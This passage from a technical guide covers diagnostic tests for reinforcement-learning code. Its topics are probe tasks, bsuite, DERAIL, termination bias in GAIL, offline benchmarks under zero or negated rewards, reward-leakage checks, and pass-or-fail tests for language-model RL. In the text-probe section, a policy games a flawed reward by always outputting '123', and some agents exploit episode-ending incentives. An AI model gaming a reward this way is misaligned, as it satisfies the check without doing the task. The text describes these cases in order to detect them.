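The probe also needs a strict comparison of the learned values with the correct ones at the end of training. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* stores the correct values, but its training functions don't raise an error when the agent's values are wrong. Some of the assertions are commented out, and the multi-agent version makes the comparison but doesn't use the result. The tolerances are between 0.1 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving out the discount changes $V_0$ by only 0.01, so even the restored assertions wouldn't catch that bug. Catching it requires restoring the assertions and either lowering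 $\gamma$ or tightening the tolerance.

### Suites that vary one difficulty at a time

Each probe has a right answer that correct code should reach. Two other sets of small tasks instead gradually increase one difficulty and measure when an agent starts to fail.

Osband and colleagues developed the suite, called bsuite, at DeepMind. Each experiment fixes the tasks, the number of episodes and the analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 1. They group the scores under seven capabilities, including exploration, memory and tolerance of noisy rewards. One group of experiments multiplies the rewards by constants from 0.01 to 100, so it can detect the sensitivity to reward scale that Henderson and colleagues found in DDPG. No single task takes more than 30 minutes, and a full evaluation of DQN cost less than $6 at 2019 prices. Osband and colleagues also ran an agent that acts at random, and it scored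 poorly throughout, which is a useful check on the tests.

The memory experiment shows why it helps to vary the difficulty. The agent sees +1 or −1 on the first step and must choose the matching action on step $N$, with no further hints. An A2C agent with a recurrent network did well up to $N = 30$ and was essentially random beyond that, because of a setting that passed gradients back through only 30 steps during training. On a full-length game, the same limit would have shown up only as a mediocre score.

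MDP Playground generates its toy tasks automatically. In Rajan and colleagues' experiments, the discrete tasks have eight states and eight actions, with a separate parameter for each difficulty, such as the delay before a reward arrives or the share of state sequences that pay. Any parameter that the user doesn't set stays at an easy default. Rajan and colleagues describe two faults that they found this way:

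- The DQN agent supplied with bsuite scored higher in proportion to the share of sequences that paid, but bsuite's other agents didn't. It turned out that this agent took random actions at a fixed rate throughout training, while the others reduced the rate over time.
- In one version of a widely used library, Rainbow, an extension of DQN, failed to learn although plain DQN learned. Rajan and colleagues removed Rainbow's additions one at a time on a toy task with image observations and found that its noisy networks, a component that drives exploration, were broken. Rainbow had the same trouble on Atari, where each of those comparisons would have taken days.

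### DERAIL

These suites give the agent its reward, so they test only the optimiser. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, which they describe as the first diagnostic suite for algorithms that learn a reward or a policy from human data. They followed three principles. Each task tests one capability or one common flaw, so that a failure points to a specific problem (isolation). Tasks are as simple as possible, so they are fast enough to run on many seeds and work with many algorithms (parsimony). The suite as a whole tests a broad range of abilities (coverage).

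| Task | What the agent has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Reach a goal by a safe path, avoiding a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time | Chance in the environment |
| NoisyObs | Walk to the centre of a 5×5 grid and stay there, with 20 random numbers mixed into each observation | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
| Branching | Make ten two-way choices, with a reward only if all are right | Exploration |
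| Parabola | Adjust its height at each step to follow a random parabola | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a 50-number list with the larger sum | High-dimensional inputs |
| InitShift | Reach the best leaf of a small tree from a starting point the expert never visited | Changed conditions |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a random goal ten steps away on a large grid | Unseen states |
| Sort | Sort four random numbers by swapping pairs | Learning to compare |

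There are also two EarlyTerm tasks, which test for termination bias and which the next section covers.

Freire and colleagues tested several implementations of GAIL and AIRL. They also tested two tabular forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations; behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's actions by supervised learning; and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, which learned from synthetic labels. They ran every algorithm for 500,000 steps on each of 15 seeds, mostly with default settings and no tuning. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy and contained as many steps as the training run, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain any failures.

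Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert. In the tasks with discrete states, Freire and colleagues found the expert by value iteration and computed each policy's expected return exactly. In those tasks, a score of 1 therefore corresponds to the optimal return, $J(\pi^*)$, and the scores have no evaluation noise. As a baseline, they trained PPO on the true reward.

### How the baseline changes the reading

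Most PPO seeds came close to expert performance, but on Sort some fell short even with the true reward. Most imitation and reward-learning algorithms also did reasonably well on Sort but did not match the expert. Since PPO had trouble there too, reward learning probably does not explain their entire shortfall.

Behavioural cloning involves no reinforcement learning, so the baseline cannot help explain why cloning got no reward on Sort. Freire and colleagues suspect that cloning generalises worse to new states than methods that learn a reward.

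On RiskyPath, the failure lies in the reward learner. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt) assumes that an expert produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and if it takes the shortcut and avoids disaster, it arrives one step sooner than by the safe path. The successful shortcut therefore gets $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of the safe trajectory, or 1.36 times after accounting for the 50% chance of disaster. Disaster gives a reward of −100, so the weight of that outcome is practically zero. If we compare only these plans, MaxEnt predicts that an expert who knows the true reward would take the shortcut about 58% of the time. The prediction would be the same if disaster gave −1,000. The shortcut is actually a terrible choice,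 since half of the time it lowers the total reward by at least 100.

As expected, MaxEnt did poorly on this task. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later version that accounts for the expert's inability to control chance events, did well. Both implementations come from the imitation library and learned from optimal demonstrations, so MaxEnt's model of the expert is the likely cause of the difference. Comparing MaxEnt with the PPO baseline gives weaker evidence, because the PPO implementation comes from a different library and shares little with the other two.

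The suite's implementations come from four code bases, so training PPO on the true reward shows that a standard optimiser can learn a task within 500,000 steps, but not that the optimiser inside each GAIL or AIRL implementation works. On Parabola, one AIRL implementation came close to the expert while another did worse than random. One GAIL implementation scored significantly lower than the other two on four tasks. Either a bug or a difference in default settings could explain these results. To tell which, someone would have to run each implementation's own optimiser on the true reward.

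Behavioural cloning can serve as a second baseline. It matched the expert on LargestSum, where most other algorithms fell short, so the demonstrations contained enough information and the problem lay in learning a reward or optimising it. Some variants failed because they learned a reward that depends only on the state. An episode of LargestSum is a single decision, so such a reward is the same for either answer, and no optimiser could learn the task from it.

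Every algorithm that relied on demonstrations failed on InitShift, which can happen even without a bug. The expert starts at the root of the tree and always takes action 1, while the learner starts on a branch that the expert never enters, where action 0 is better. Algorithms that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because they had learned to reward action 1. The preference method succeeded because it compares trajectories from the learner's starting point. A failed diagnostic task is evidence of a bug only if correct code could pass it with the data it gets.

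### Fixing exploration in preference learning

The preference method did worse on Branching than the algorithms given demonstrations, and its results varied a lot between seeds. Branching has the same search problem as the ten-choice task from the section on theory. An algorithm given demonstrations can copy the path, but the preference method has to find it several times before the learned reward changes much.

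Freire and colleagues found a possible cause of the problem in a further experiment on NoisyObs, which used a 7×7 grid, 24 seeds and 3 million steps, and varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500. The average return was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5, even though more noise should only make the task harder. With few random inputs, some seeds did very well and others badly. Freire and colleagues think noise kept the policy's behaviour varied for longer, so the reward learner received more kinds of clips.

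They describe the underlying problem as a loop. Suppose the policy stumbles on a very good state that it has never visited before. The learned reward for that state is arbitrary, and probably lower than for a fairly good state that has already won comparisons. Training then steers the policy away from the new state, so few clips show it and the learned reward never improves there. They tried three changes:

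| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly, so that it stays varied for longer | A modest gain on Branching |
| Take a random action 10% of the time when collecting clips for comparison | Better on Branching and LargestSum, and similar or better on every other task |
| Add a reward for visiting states and actions that are rare in the comparisons | Better on Branching and LargestSum, but poor on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably from too much exploration |

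The random actions worked best overall, and they are also the smallest change, since they affect only the clips and not the policy's training. It would be hard to assign this fault to either the reward learner or the optimiser. PPO can pass the task when trained on the true reward, and the reward network can fit its comparisons well, but the combination can still fail because each supplies the other's data. In the sequence of steps from the section on design, the fault would first appear when the developer retrains the reward model during the run.

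### Whether passing predicts success on large tasks

According to Freire and colleagues, the purpose of coverage is to give confidence that an algorithm that passes every diagnostic task will also do well on general ones. *DERAIL* contains no large tasks, so it doesn't test whether this holds. A direct test would score a collection of correct and faulty implementations on both small tasks and full benchmarks, then measure how well the small-task scores predict the benchmark scores. Rajan and colleagues didn't run this test either, but they provide the closest evidence.

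Rajan and colleagues added the same difficulties to toy tasks and to Atari games or simulated robots, and checked whether performance ranked the difficulty settings in the same order. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 experiments and positive in four of the other five. It was 0 in the remaining experiment, which delayed DQN's rewards on Breakout. They think that Breakout already has long delays, so adding more makes little difference. If each experiment compared five settings, as their toy experiment on delays did, two unrelated rankings would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time, or in about three of 24 experiments. The actual count was far higher, so the trends do seem to carry over from the toy tasks.

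However, this evidence is about which difficulties hurt an agent, not whether its code is correct. It suggests that an agent hurt by delayed rewards in a toy task will usually be hurt by them in a game too, but it doesn't show whether an agent that passes the toy task will play the game well. Rajan and colleagues advise against using toy tasks to choose settings for large ones, since larger networks need different settings, and they expect toy tasks to miss finer differences between agents.

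Good diagnostic scores didn't guarantee success on the Ant robot. In *DERAIL*, the imitation library's AIRL with state-action rewards was among the strongest performers, with high returns on most tasks and less variation than most algorithms. The version of the library's AIRL that scored far below the expert on Ant came two years later. This is only one loose comparison, since the versions differ and the settings may too.

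A failure on a probe is much stronger evidence than a pass. Correct code with sensible settings should learn that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, so a failure to learn this means something is broken. A pass rules out only the faults that the task exercises. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* claims only that toy problems with known optimal returns will reveal "any extreme bugs".

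Small tasks can miss faults that depend on scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions code that loses information when the replay buffer (a store of past experience) fills up and starts overwriting old entries. AgileRL's example check for DQN stores 1,000 steps in a buffer that holds 1,000, so it never overwrites anything. It also collects all the steps with random actions before training starts, so the agent never acts on what it has learned. The check can pass even if the code that feeds new experience back into training is broken.

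Small tasks usually run in a single process. Large training systems spread the sampling over many machines, so samples may come from an out-of-date policy or arrive in the wrong order, and a single-process test can't detect either problem. Small tasks can also miss numerical errors. An error of 0.1% in an action's probability makes no visible difference in a one-step task, but in a response of 1,000 tokens, if all the errors point the same way, the probability of the whole response is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Developers can catch some of these faults by running the small tasks through the full training system, with its parallel workers and usual number format, instead of a separate test script. They still need a true-reward run at close to full size to find faults that appear only with large networks or long episodes.

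## Zero, constant and reversed rewards in imitation and offline learning

A true-reward run shows whether an agent can succeed with the right reward, but not whether it needed that reward. The developer can test this by training the same code on an uninformative reward, such as zero, a constant or random numbers. Suppose the agent scores 0.95 with the true reward and 0.90 with a constant reward. If it scores 0.92 with a learned reward, that reward may have contributed almost nothing. The true-reward run is also a weak test of the code in such a task, because a bug that replaced every reward with the same number would lower the score by only 0.05.

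Reversing the reward, by multiplying the true reward by −1, makes the test harsher. A working optimiser should then move away from success, so a high score means that something other than the reward is producing the agent's behaviour. The cause is often episode length in imitation learning and the data in offline learning.

### How the sign of a reward can look like skill

Termination bias is an incentive to prolong or end episodes that comes from the reward's sign, regardless of the behavior the reward is meant to encourage. GAIL is prone to it because each of its usual rewards has a fixed sign, positive for $-\log(1-D)$ and negative for $\log D$, where $D$ is high for the expert's actions. Ending an episode in effect gives the agent zero reward for the remaining time, so the agent does better to prolong episodes when rewards are positive and end them when rewards are negative.

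Freire and colleagues built two of DERAIL's diagnostic tasks to detect this. The agent moves back and forth between two states, or leaves the second state for a third, which ends the episode. Episodes can end after two steps and last at most ten. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Now suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every action:

| Episode | True return, EarlyTerm+ | True return, EarlyTerm− | Total of $-\log(1-D)$ | Total of $\log D$ |
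|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after 2 steps | 2 | −2 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Lasts 10 steps | 10 | −10 | 6.93 | −6.93 |

With $-\log(1-D)$, the agent does best by lasting all ten steps. The expert also does this in EarlyTerm+, so the agent scores 1 on DERAIL's scale without any information about the expert. In EarlyTerm−, lasting all ten steps is the worst possible behaviour. Random play there lasts 3.9 steps on average and scores 0, so an agent that always lasts ten steps would score about −3.3.

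The three GAIL implementations in DERAIL behaved similarly. Two of them, from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from an inverse reinforcement learning code base, did the reverse. A benchmark with only one of the two tasks would have ranked the implementations by the sign of their rewards.

The preference method's results on these tasks ranged from random to expert level, depending on the seed. It compared clips of equal length, and since every step earns the same reward, all the clips tied. The reward network therefore kept its random initial values, which favoured long or short episodes by chance. Such comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and this is harmless only when all episodes are the same length.

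The effect is also large in a standard benchmark. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on the Hopper robot task, where an episode ends when the robot falls. They used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator at 0.5, which made the reward constant. The agent earned about 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. A GAIL agent that scored 1,500 on this task would be halfway from zero to the expert's score, but only a quarter of the way from the constant-reward agent's score to the expert's.

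Negative constant rewards can produce the same illusion in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, used $\log D$ as the reward, with $D$ fixed at 0.5, in several gridworlds. In the simpler ones, the agent learned to complete the task just to stop receiving negative rewards.

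Training the discriminator properly doesn't remove the bias. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back to state 1 once before reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 to the step to the goal, and 0 to the step back. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, because on the detour the agent collects the reward for the step from state 1 to state 2 twice.

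Jena and colleagues calculate how strong this incentive to delay finishing can become. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of $R$ for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating has a discounted return of $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds $R$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.618. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is almost $50R$.

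### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues' fix is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If the last step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and every step in the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{end}}$, the return from the last step onwards is

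$$r_{\text{last}} + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots)\, r_{\text{end}} = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{end}}$$

In EarlyTerm−, the expert reaches this state after two steps, so the discriminator would learn to reward it. But the expert avoids it in EarlyTerm+, so an agent would earn little by ending the episode early there.

They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. The agent failed completely with $-\log(1-D)$ and no absorbing state, despite 600 human demonstrations, but learned quickly with the fix.

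Jena and colleagues object that the fix can fail when an episode can end in several ways. In one of their gridworlds, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. Both endings lead to the same absorbing state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted reward after the episode ends adds up to 99 times the absorbing state's reward, which can outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong last step. In the gridworlds with wrong endings, their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method and GAIL with $\log D$ both converged to poor policies. But they had rewritten the method for a different kind of optimiser, so the experiment isn't a direct test of the original code.

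They recommend $\log D - \log(1-D)$, a "neutral" reward that AIRL also uses. It is zero at $D = 0.5$, so an untrained discriminator favours neither longer nor shorter episodes. It did better than the other rewards in their tasks with several endings. Their proof that it removes both biases assumes an ideal discriminator that gives $+R$ for expert actions and $-R$ for the rest. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that early in real training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's poor actions from the expert's, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

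Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) may provide an example in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*. They trained GAIL with the neutral reward and without the absorbing state. On Hopper it averaged 13 points over five seeds, while PPO trained on the true reward averaged 1,114, so the optimiser could learn the task. A score of 13 suggests that the robot fell almost at once. It would do this if its rewards were negative, because falling ends the episode, but other causes are possible.

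### Tasks with a fixed length

Making every episode equally long prevents this problem. If the short episode in the table above also ran for ten steps, with the agent stuck in its final state, every policy would receive the same total of 6.93 from a constant reward, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

The documentation for the imitation library recommends this for all evaluation of imitation and reward learning. It argues that the condition that ends an episode gives information about the reward, because someone designed it with the task in mind. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it drives up a hill, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. By this argument, Kostrikov and colleagues' fix makes comparisons fairer, because every algorithm can exploit the ending equally well, but it doesn't remove the information.

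By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference method on episodes of variable length. The user can override the check, for example to study the bias itself. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and does not use episode length. The companion suite seals provides fixed-length versions of many standard robot tasks. The documentation allows an exception when the ending is trivial and the goal is complex, such as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over, but says researchers should still disclose the leak.

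Training usually takes longer with fixed-length episodes, because the agent keeps practising in hopeless situations that early termination would have cut short. A developer who converts a task to fixed-length episodes therefore has to repeat the true-reward run on the new version. If conversion is impossible, the developer can train once with a positive constant reward and once with a negative one, and use the better score as the baseline. Random rewards between 0 and 1 can't replace these two runs, because they average 0.5 and so act as a positive constant.

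### Offline benchmarks that need no reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without acting in the environment during training. *D4RL* (2020) introduced a widely used suite of offline tasks and datasets. If the actions in the data are already good, an agent can do well by copying them, whatever the rewards.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much the reward matters by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training as usual. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already reported the surprising result that the reward makes little difference on many of the benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR),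 averaged over three seeds.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86% |
| Merging traffic, random driving | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 58% |
| Half Cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| Half Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |

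Degradation measures how much the reward matters. It is the difference between the true reward's score and the best baseline's, divided by the difference between the true reward's score and the worst baseline's. The baselines are the two uninformative rewards and what appears to be a random policy. Only five of the 17 datasets reached Shin and colleagues' threshold of 20%. On the Hopper data, a bug that replaced every reward with the average would have slightly improved the score.

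Shin and colleagues found that the reward matters most when the data are random or come from many different tasks. In the maze data, for example, an agent travels to randomly chosen places, so copying it doesn't lead to any particular goal. AWR copies the actions in the data but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, so with a reward of zero it becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

Zero degradation can also mean that the true-reward run failed. AWR scored 4,096 from medium-skill Half Cheetah data but 468 from expert data, so the expert row is weak evidence about whether the reward matters. One dataset of kitchen tasks also passed the threshold, but its scores with the true reward and with zero reward both rounded to 0.3, which is weak evidence with three seeds.

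This check changes how the results for learned rewards should be read. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100, the paper's best-performing way of choosing comparisons scored 93.5 on the small maze. The average reward gets only about 13 there, so the score is good evidence that the method learned a useful reward. On medium-skill Half Cheetah the method scored 103.0, but the average reward gets about 97, so that score is very weak evidence.

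### Survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues independently found the same effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and studied it on a much larger scale, training about 16,000 agents. They used three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward negated. They tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, which cover three robots and five levels of data quality, and on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each final result is an average over ten seeds.

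The table shows D4RL scores for one of the algorithms, ATAC, on a scale where random play gets 0 and an expert about 100. "Replay" data come from many stages of an agent's training.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
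| Hopper, medium replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half Cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half Cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards did better than the agent trained with the true one. The negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward, yet the agent trained with it stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. Copying the data can't explain this, because the agent trained by behavioural cloning stayed up for only 541 steps.

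The first part of Li and colleagues' explanation is pessimism. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so most offline algorithms assign pessimistic values to anything the data don't cover. In Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gets −1 on every step forever has a return of −100, but the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour can fall as low as −200. In that case, even an agent penalised on every step does better by staying where it has data. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct, and they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data in the long run.

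The second part is the coverage of the data. When a Hopper robot falls, its episode stops, so long stretches of data exist only for robots that stayed upright. To remain within the data, an agent must also stay upright. In the medium Hopper data, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. The effect is stronger with expert data, because an agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert.

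The failures fit this account. All Half Cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality, and wrong rewards did no better than cloning in most cases. In the mixture of medium and expert data, an agent can run well or badly while staying within the data, and the wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by about half. The replay data also contain many ways to survive, and the true reward had a clear advantage there.

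For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues had to remove the final step of every fall from the data when they used a wrong reward, because a recorded fall would otherwise count as behavior the data covers. They did not remove these steps in the main true-reward runs, which can make the comparison misleading. On the random Hopper data, the zero reward scored 22.6 and the true reward 5.6. With the falls removed for both, the true reward scored 18.8, and the difference is within the noise.

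The same mismatch affects CQL, another of the algorithms. On the medium Walker2d data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. It also scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed, so the missing steps, rather than the zero reward, caused the collapse. Li and colleagues included these extra runs as a check, and suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without the episode endings.

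The other problem is that the agents trained on wrong rewards got some help from the true reward during tuning. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism, and kept the one with the highest true score. A developer without access to the true reward might do worse.

Results on Meta-World were similar. On a task where the robot inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for cloning. However, Li and colleagues had changed the environment so that success ended the episode. The original episodes all last 500 steps, and they note that data from those episodes would not generally have this bias. Whether the task needed a reward therefore depended partly on whether episodes ended at success.

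They suggest running wrong rewards routinely and using the worst of the three scores to measure a dataset's bias. If $J^*$ is the best attainable score, the measure is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\}}$$

With $J^* = 100$, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed Half Cheetah data. A value near 1 means that at least one wrong reward leads to almost total failure. The measure depends on both the algorithm and the data, so a developer should compute it with the algorithm they plan to use.

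### Blanking out the environment's reward

An imitation learner may also succeed because it is using the true reward by mistake. Most simulators return a reward at every step, and offline datasets store one with every action. Researchers often reuse these datasets for imitation. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, for example, used a version of D4RL, ignoring its rewards in training and using the environment's reward only for evaluation. If the code fails to replace the reward somewhere, the imitation learner becomes an ordinary reinforcement learner and may do very well.

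The leakage test is a simple way to check whether the true reward affects training. The developer wraps the environment so that the true reward goes to a separate log, used only for evaluation, and the learner receives a useless value. With the same seed and fully repeatable computation, the weights should match those from an ordinary run. If the hardware prevents exact repeats, the developer has to compare scores over several seeds.

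Replacing the environment's reward with zero is safe but can hide a leak, because code that adds this reward to the learned one can still learn well from the learned one alone. "Not a number", the marker that computers use for an invalid result, is stricter. Almost any calculation that includes it also becomes invalid, so a leak usually breaks training at once. Some libraries silently replace invalid numbers with zero, in which case large random numbers work better. Running the ordinary true-reward code through the same wrapper is a useful check on the wrapper itself. That run should fail, and if it succeeds, the wrapper isn't blocking the reward.

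Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm makes leaks less likely by storing past steps without rewards. The code adds the discriminator's current reward only when it samples a step for training. A developer can do the same with an offline dataset by deleting the reward column before the learner loads the data.

The test covers only the reward channel. Information about the true reward can still reach the learner through an on-screen score, the condition that ends the episode, or a developer who picks settings by true return. The Hopper agent that earned 1,000 points from a constant reward never read the environment's reward, so blanking it wouldn't have changed that agent.

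## Pass-or-fail tests for language-model training

Developers can test most of a language-model pipeline before they have a reward model by training on tasks that a short program can check. The program provides the true reward, and sampling, reward placement, advantages and weight updates work as they will in the real run. The tests that use the least compute need only a few tokens of output. The most informative test uses 1,460 maths problems, on which a working method should score close to 100%.

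### Text probes

AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* describes four tiny text tasks, which extend the library's probe environments to language models.

| Probe | Prompt | Correct response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Always "11" | The digit 3 | Whether generation, scoring and updates work together at all |
| Input-dependent target | One digit from 1 to 3 | The next digit, with 3 going back to 1 | Whether the policy uses the prompt |
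| Arithmetic | Two digits from 1 to 3 | The remainder when their sum is divided by 3, plus 1 | Whether the policy combines several inputs |
| Navigation | A start and a target on a line of four positions | Moves that reach the target within five turns | Multi-turn code, and memory of the first prompt |

The first two probes correspond to Choice and Matching, so only the second can detect code that pairs responses with the wrong prompts. On the arithmetic probe, a policy that uses only one of the two digits is right a third of the time if the digits are equally common, which is no better than always giving the same answer. AgileRL advises moving to the next probe only after accuracy is high and stable.

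In the three single-turn probes, the reward is +1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the output and −1 otherwise. A model that always writes "123" therefore gets full reward whatever the prompt. Some of AgileRL's demonstration scripts also measure exact matches. If the reward rises to 1 while exact matches stay at zero, the optimiser is working, but the policy is exploiting this flaw in the reward.

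The navigation probe has a similar weakness. The target appears only in the first prompt, but a model that forgets it can still reach it every time, because five turns are enough to go to one end of the four-position line and then to the other. Each extra move lowers the return by 0.1, so the developer should check the return as well as the success rate. Going from the second position to the fourth gives a return of 0.9 by the direct route and 0.7 if the model tries the wrong end first.

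### Countdown and GSM8K as first full runs

Verma recommends doing a short run of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. Every token provides a training signal, so malformed data or a crash when saving the model shows up quickly. In one healthy run, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't test the sampling, reward or advantage code.

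After an early reinforcement learning run in which the reward never changed, Verma turned to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to make a target number. The first Countdown run limited outputs to 256 tokens, and every output was cut off before it was finished. All the answers failed the check, so the rewards in each group were equal and GRPO had nothing to learn from, even though the algorithm and the reward were fine. The final version raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. Only about 3% of outputs were then too long, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

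When the reward is flat, Verma now checks whether the outputs finish, whether the verifier finds the answer in them, and whether the rewards within a group differ, all before changing the algorithm.

The next test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Accuracy under GRPO climbed quickly and levelled off at 94–95%. Verma reads this as saturation, where the model has little left to learn from the task, and distinguishes it from a collapse by checking whether rewards still vary within groups. But at 95% accuracy, at least 66% of groups of eight answers will be entirely correct, so even in a healthy run most groups have no variation in reward and give no learning signal. It therefore helps to record whether the unanimous groups are all correct or all wrong.

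The starting score matters too. In another of Verma's experiments, a model scored 89.5% on GSM8K before training and 90.5% after, a difference well within the noise on 200 problems. Accuracy would have stayed near 90% even if a broken optimiser had never changed the weights. All of these results come from one practitioner using one or a few GPUs, and some of the Countdown figures are missing from the logs, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what score to expect.

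### A dataset that a working method should master

Ordinary benchmarks make poor pass-or-fail tests because nobody knows how many of the problems the model could learn to solve. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, built a dataset to avoid this. They started with MATH, a collection of competition problems, and drew 40 answers to each problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They kept only the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A method passes if its training accuracy converges above a high threshold, such as 95%.

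When a true-reward run fails, the filter largely rules out the possibility that the pipeline works but rewards are too rare. Training draws eight answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about 17% of groups. If it solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups have all answers right or all wrong. Most groups therefore provide a training signal from the first step. The test also needs little compute. Each step uses 64 problems, so a pass through the dataset takes about 23 steps, and a run fits on one machine with eight GPUs.

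The filter depends on the model, however. Many of the 1,460 problems may be trivial for a stronger model, and some may be impossible for a weaker one, so developers should repeat the filtering before using the 95% threshold with another model.

### When two engines disagree about the same model

Qi and colleagues used the test to study the training-inference mismatch, a fault unrelated to the reward. Most pipelines run the same language model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the responses, and a training engine then recomputes their probabilities and calculates gradients. Both load the same weights, but they order and round their calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

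Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the training engine gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the inference engine's probability, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. For one prompt, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

But the responses come from the inference engine, so the code actually estimates

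$$\nabla J_{\text{biased}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

For example, suppose a response is a single token, A or B, and both earn a reward of 1. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.50. Sampling A then pushes A's score up by 0.50 and sampling B pushes it down by 0.50, so the average push is zero, as it should be when the rewards are equal. If the inference engine gives A a probability of 0.52, the average push is $0.52 \times 0.50 - 0.48 \times 0.50 = 0.02$, and training makes A more likely even though B earns the same reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the effect here, but not in general when rewards differ.

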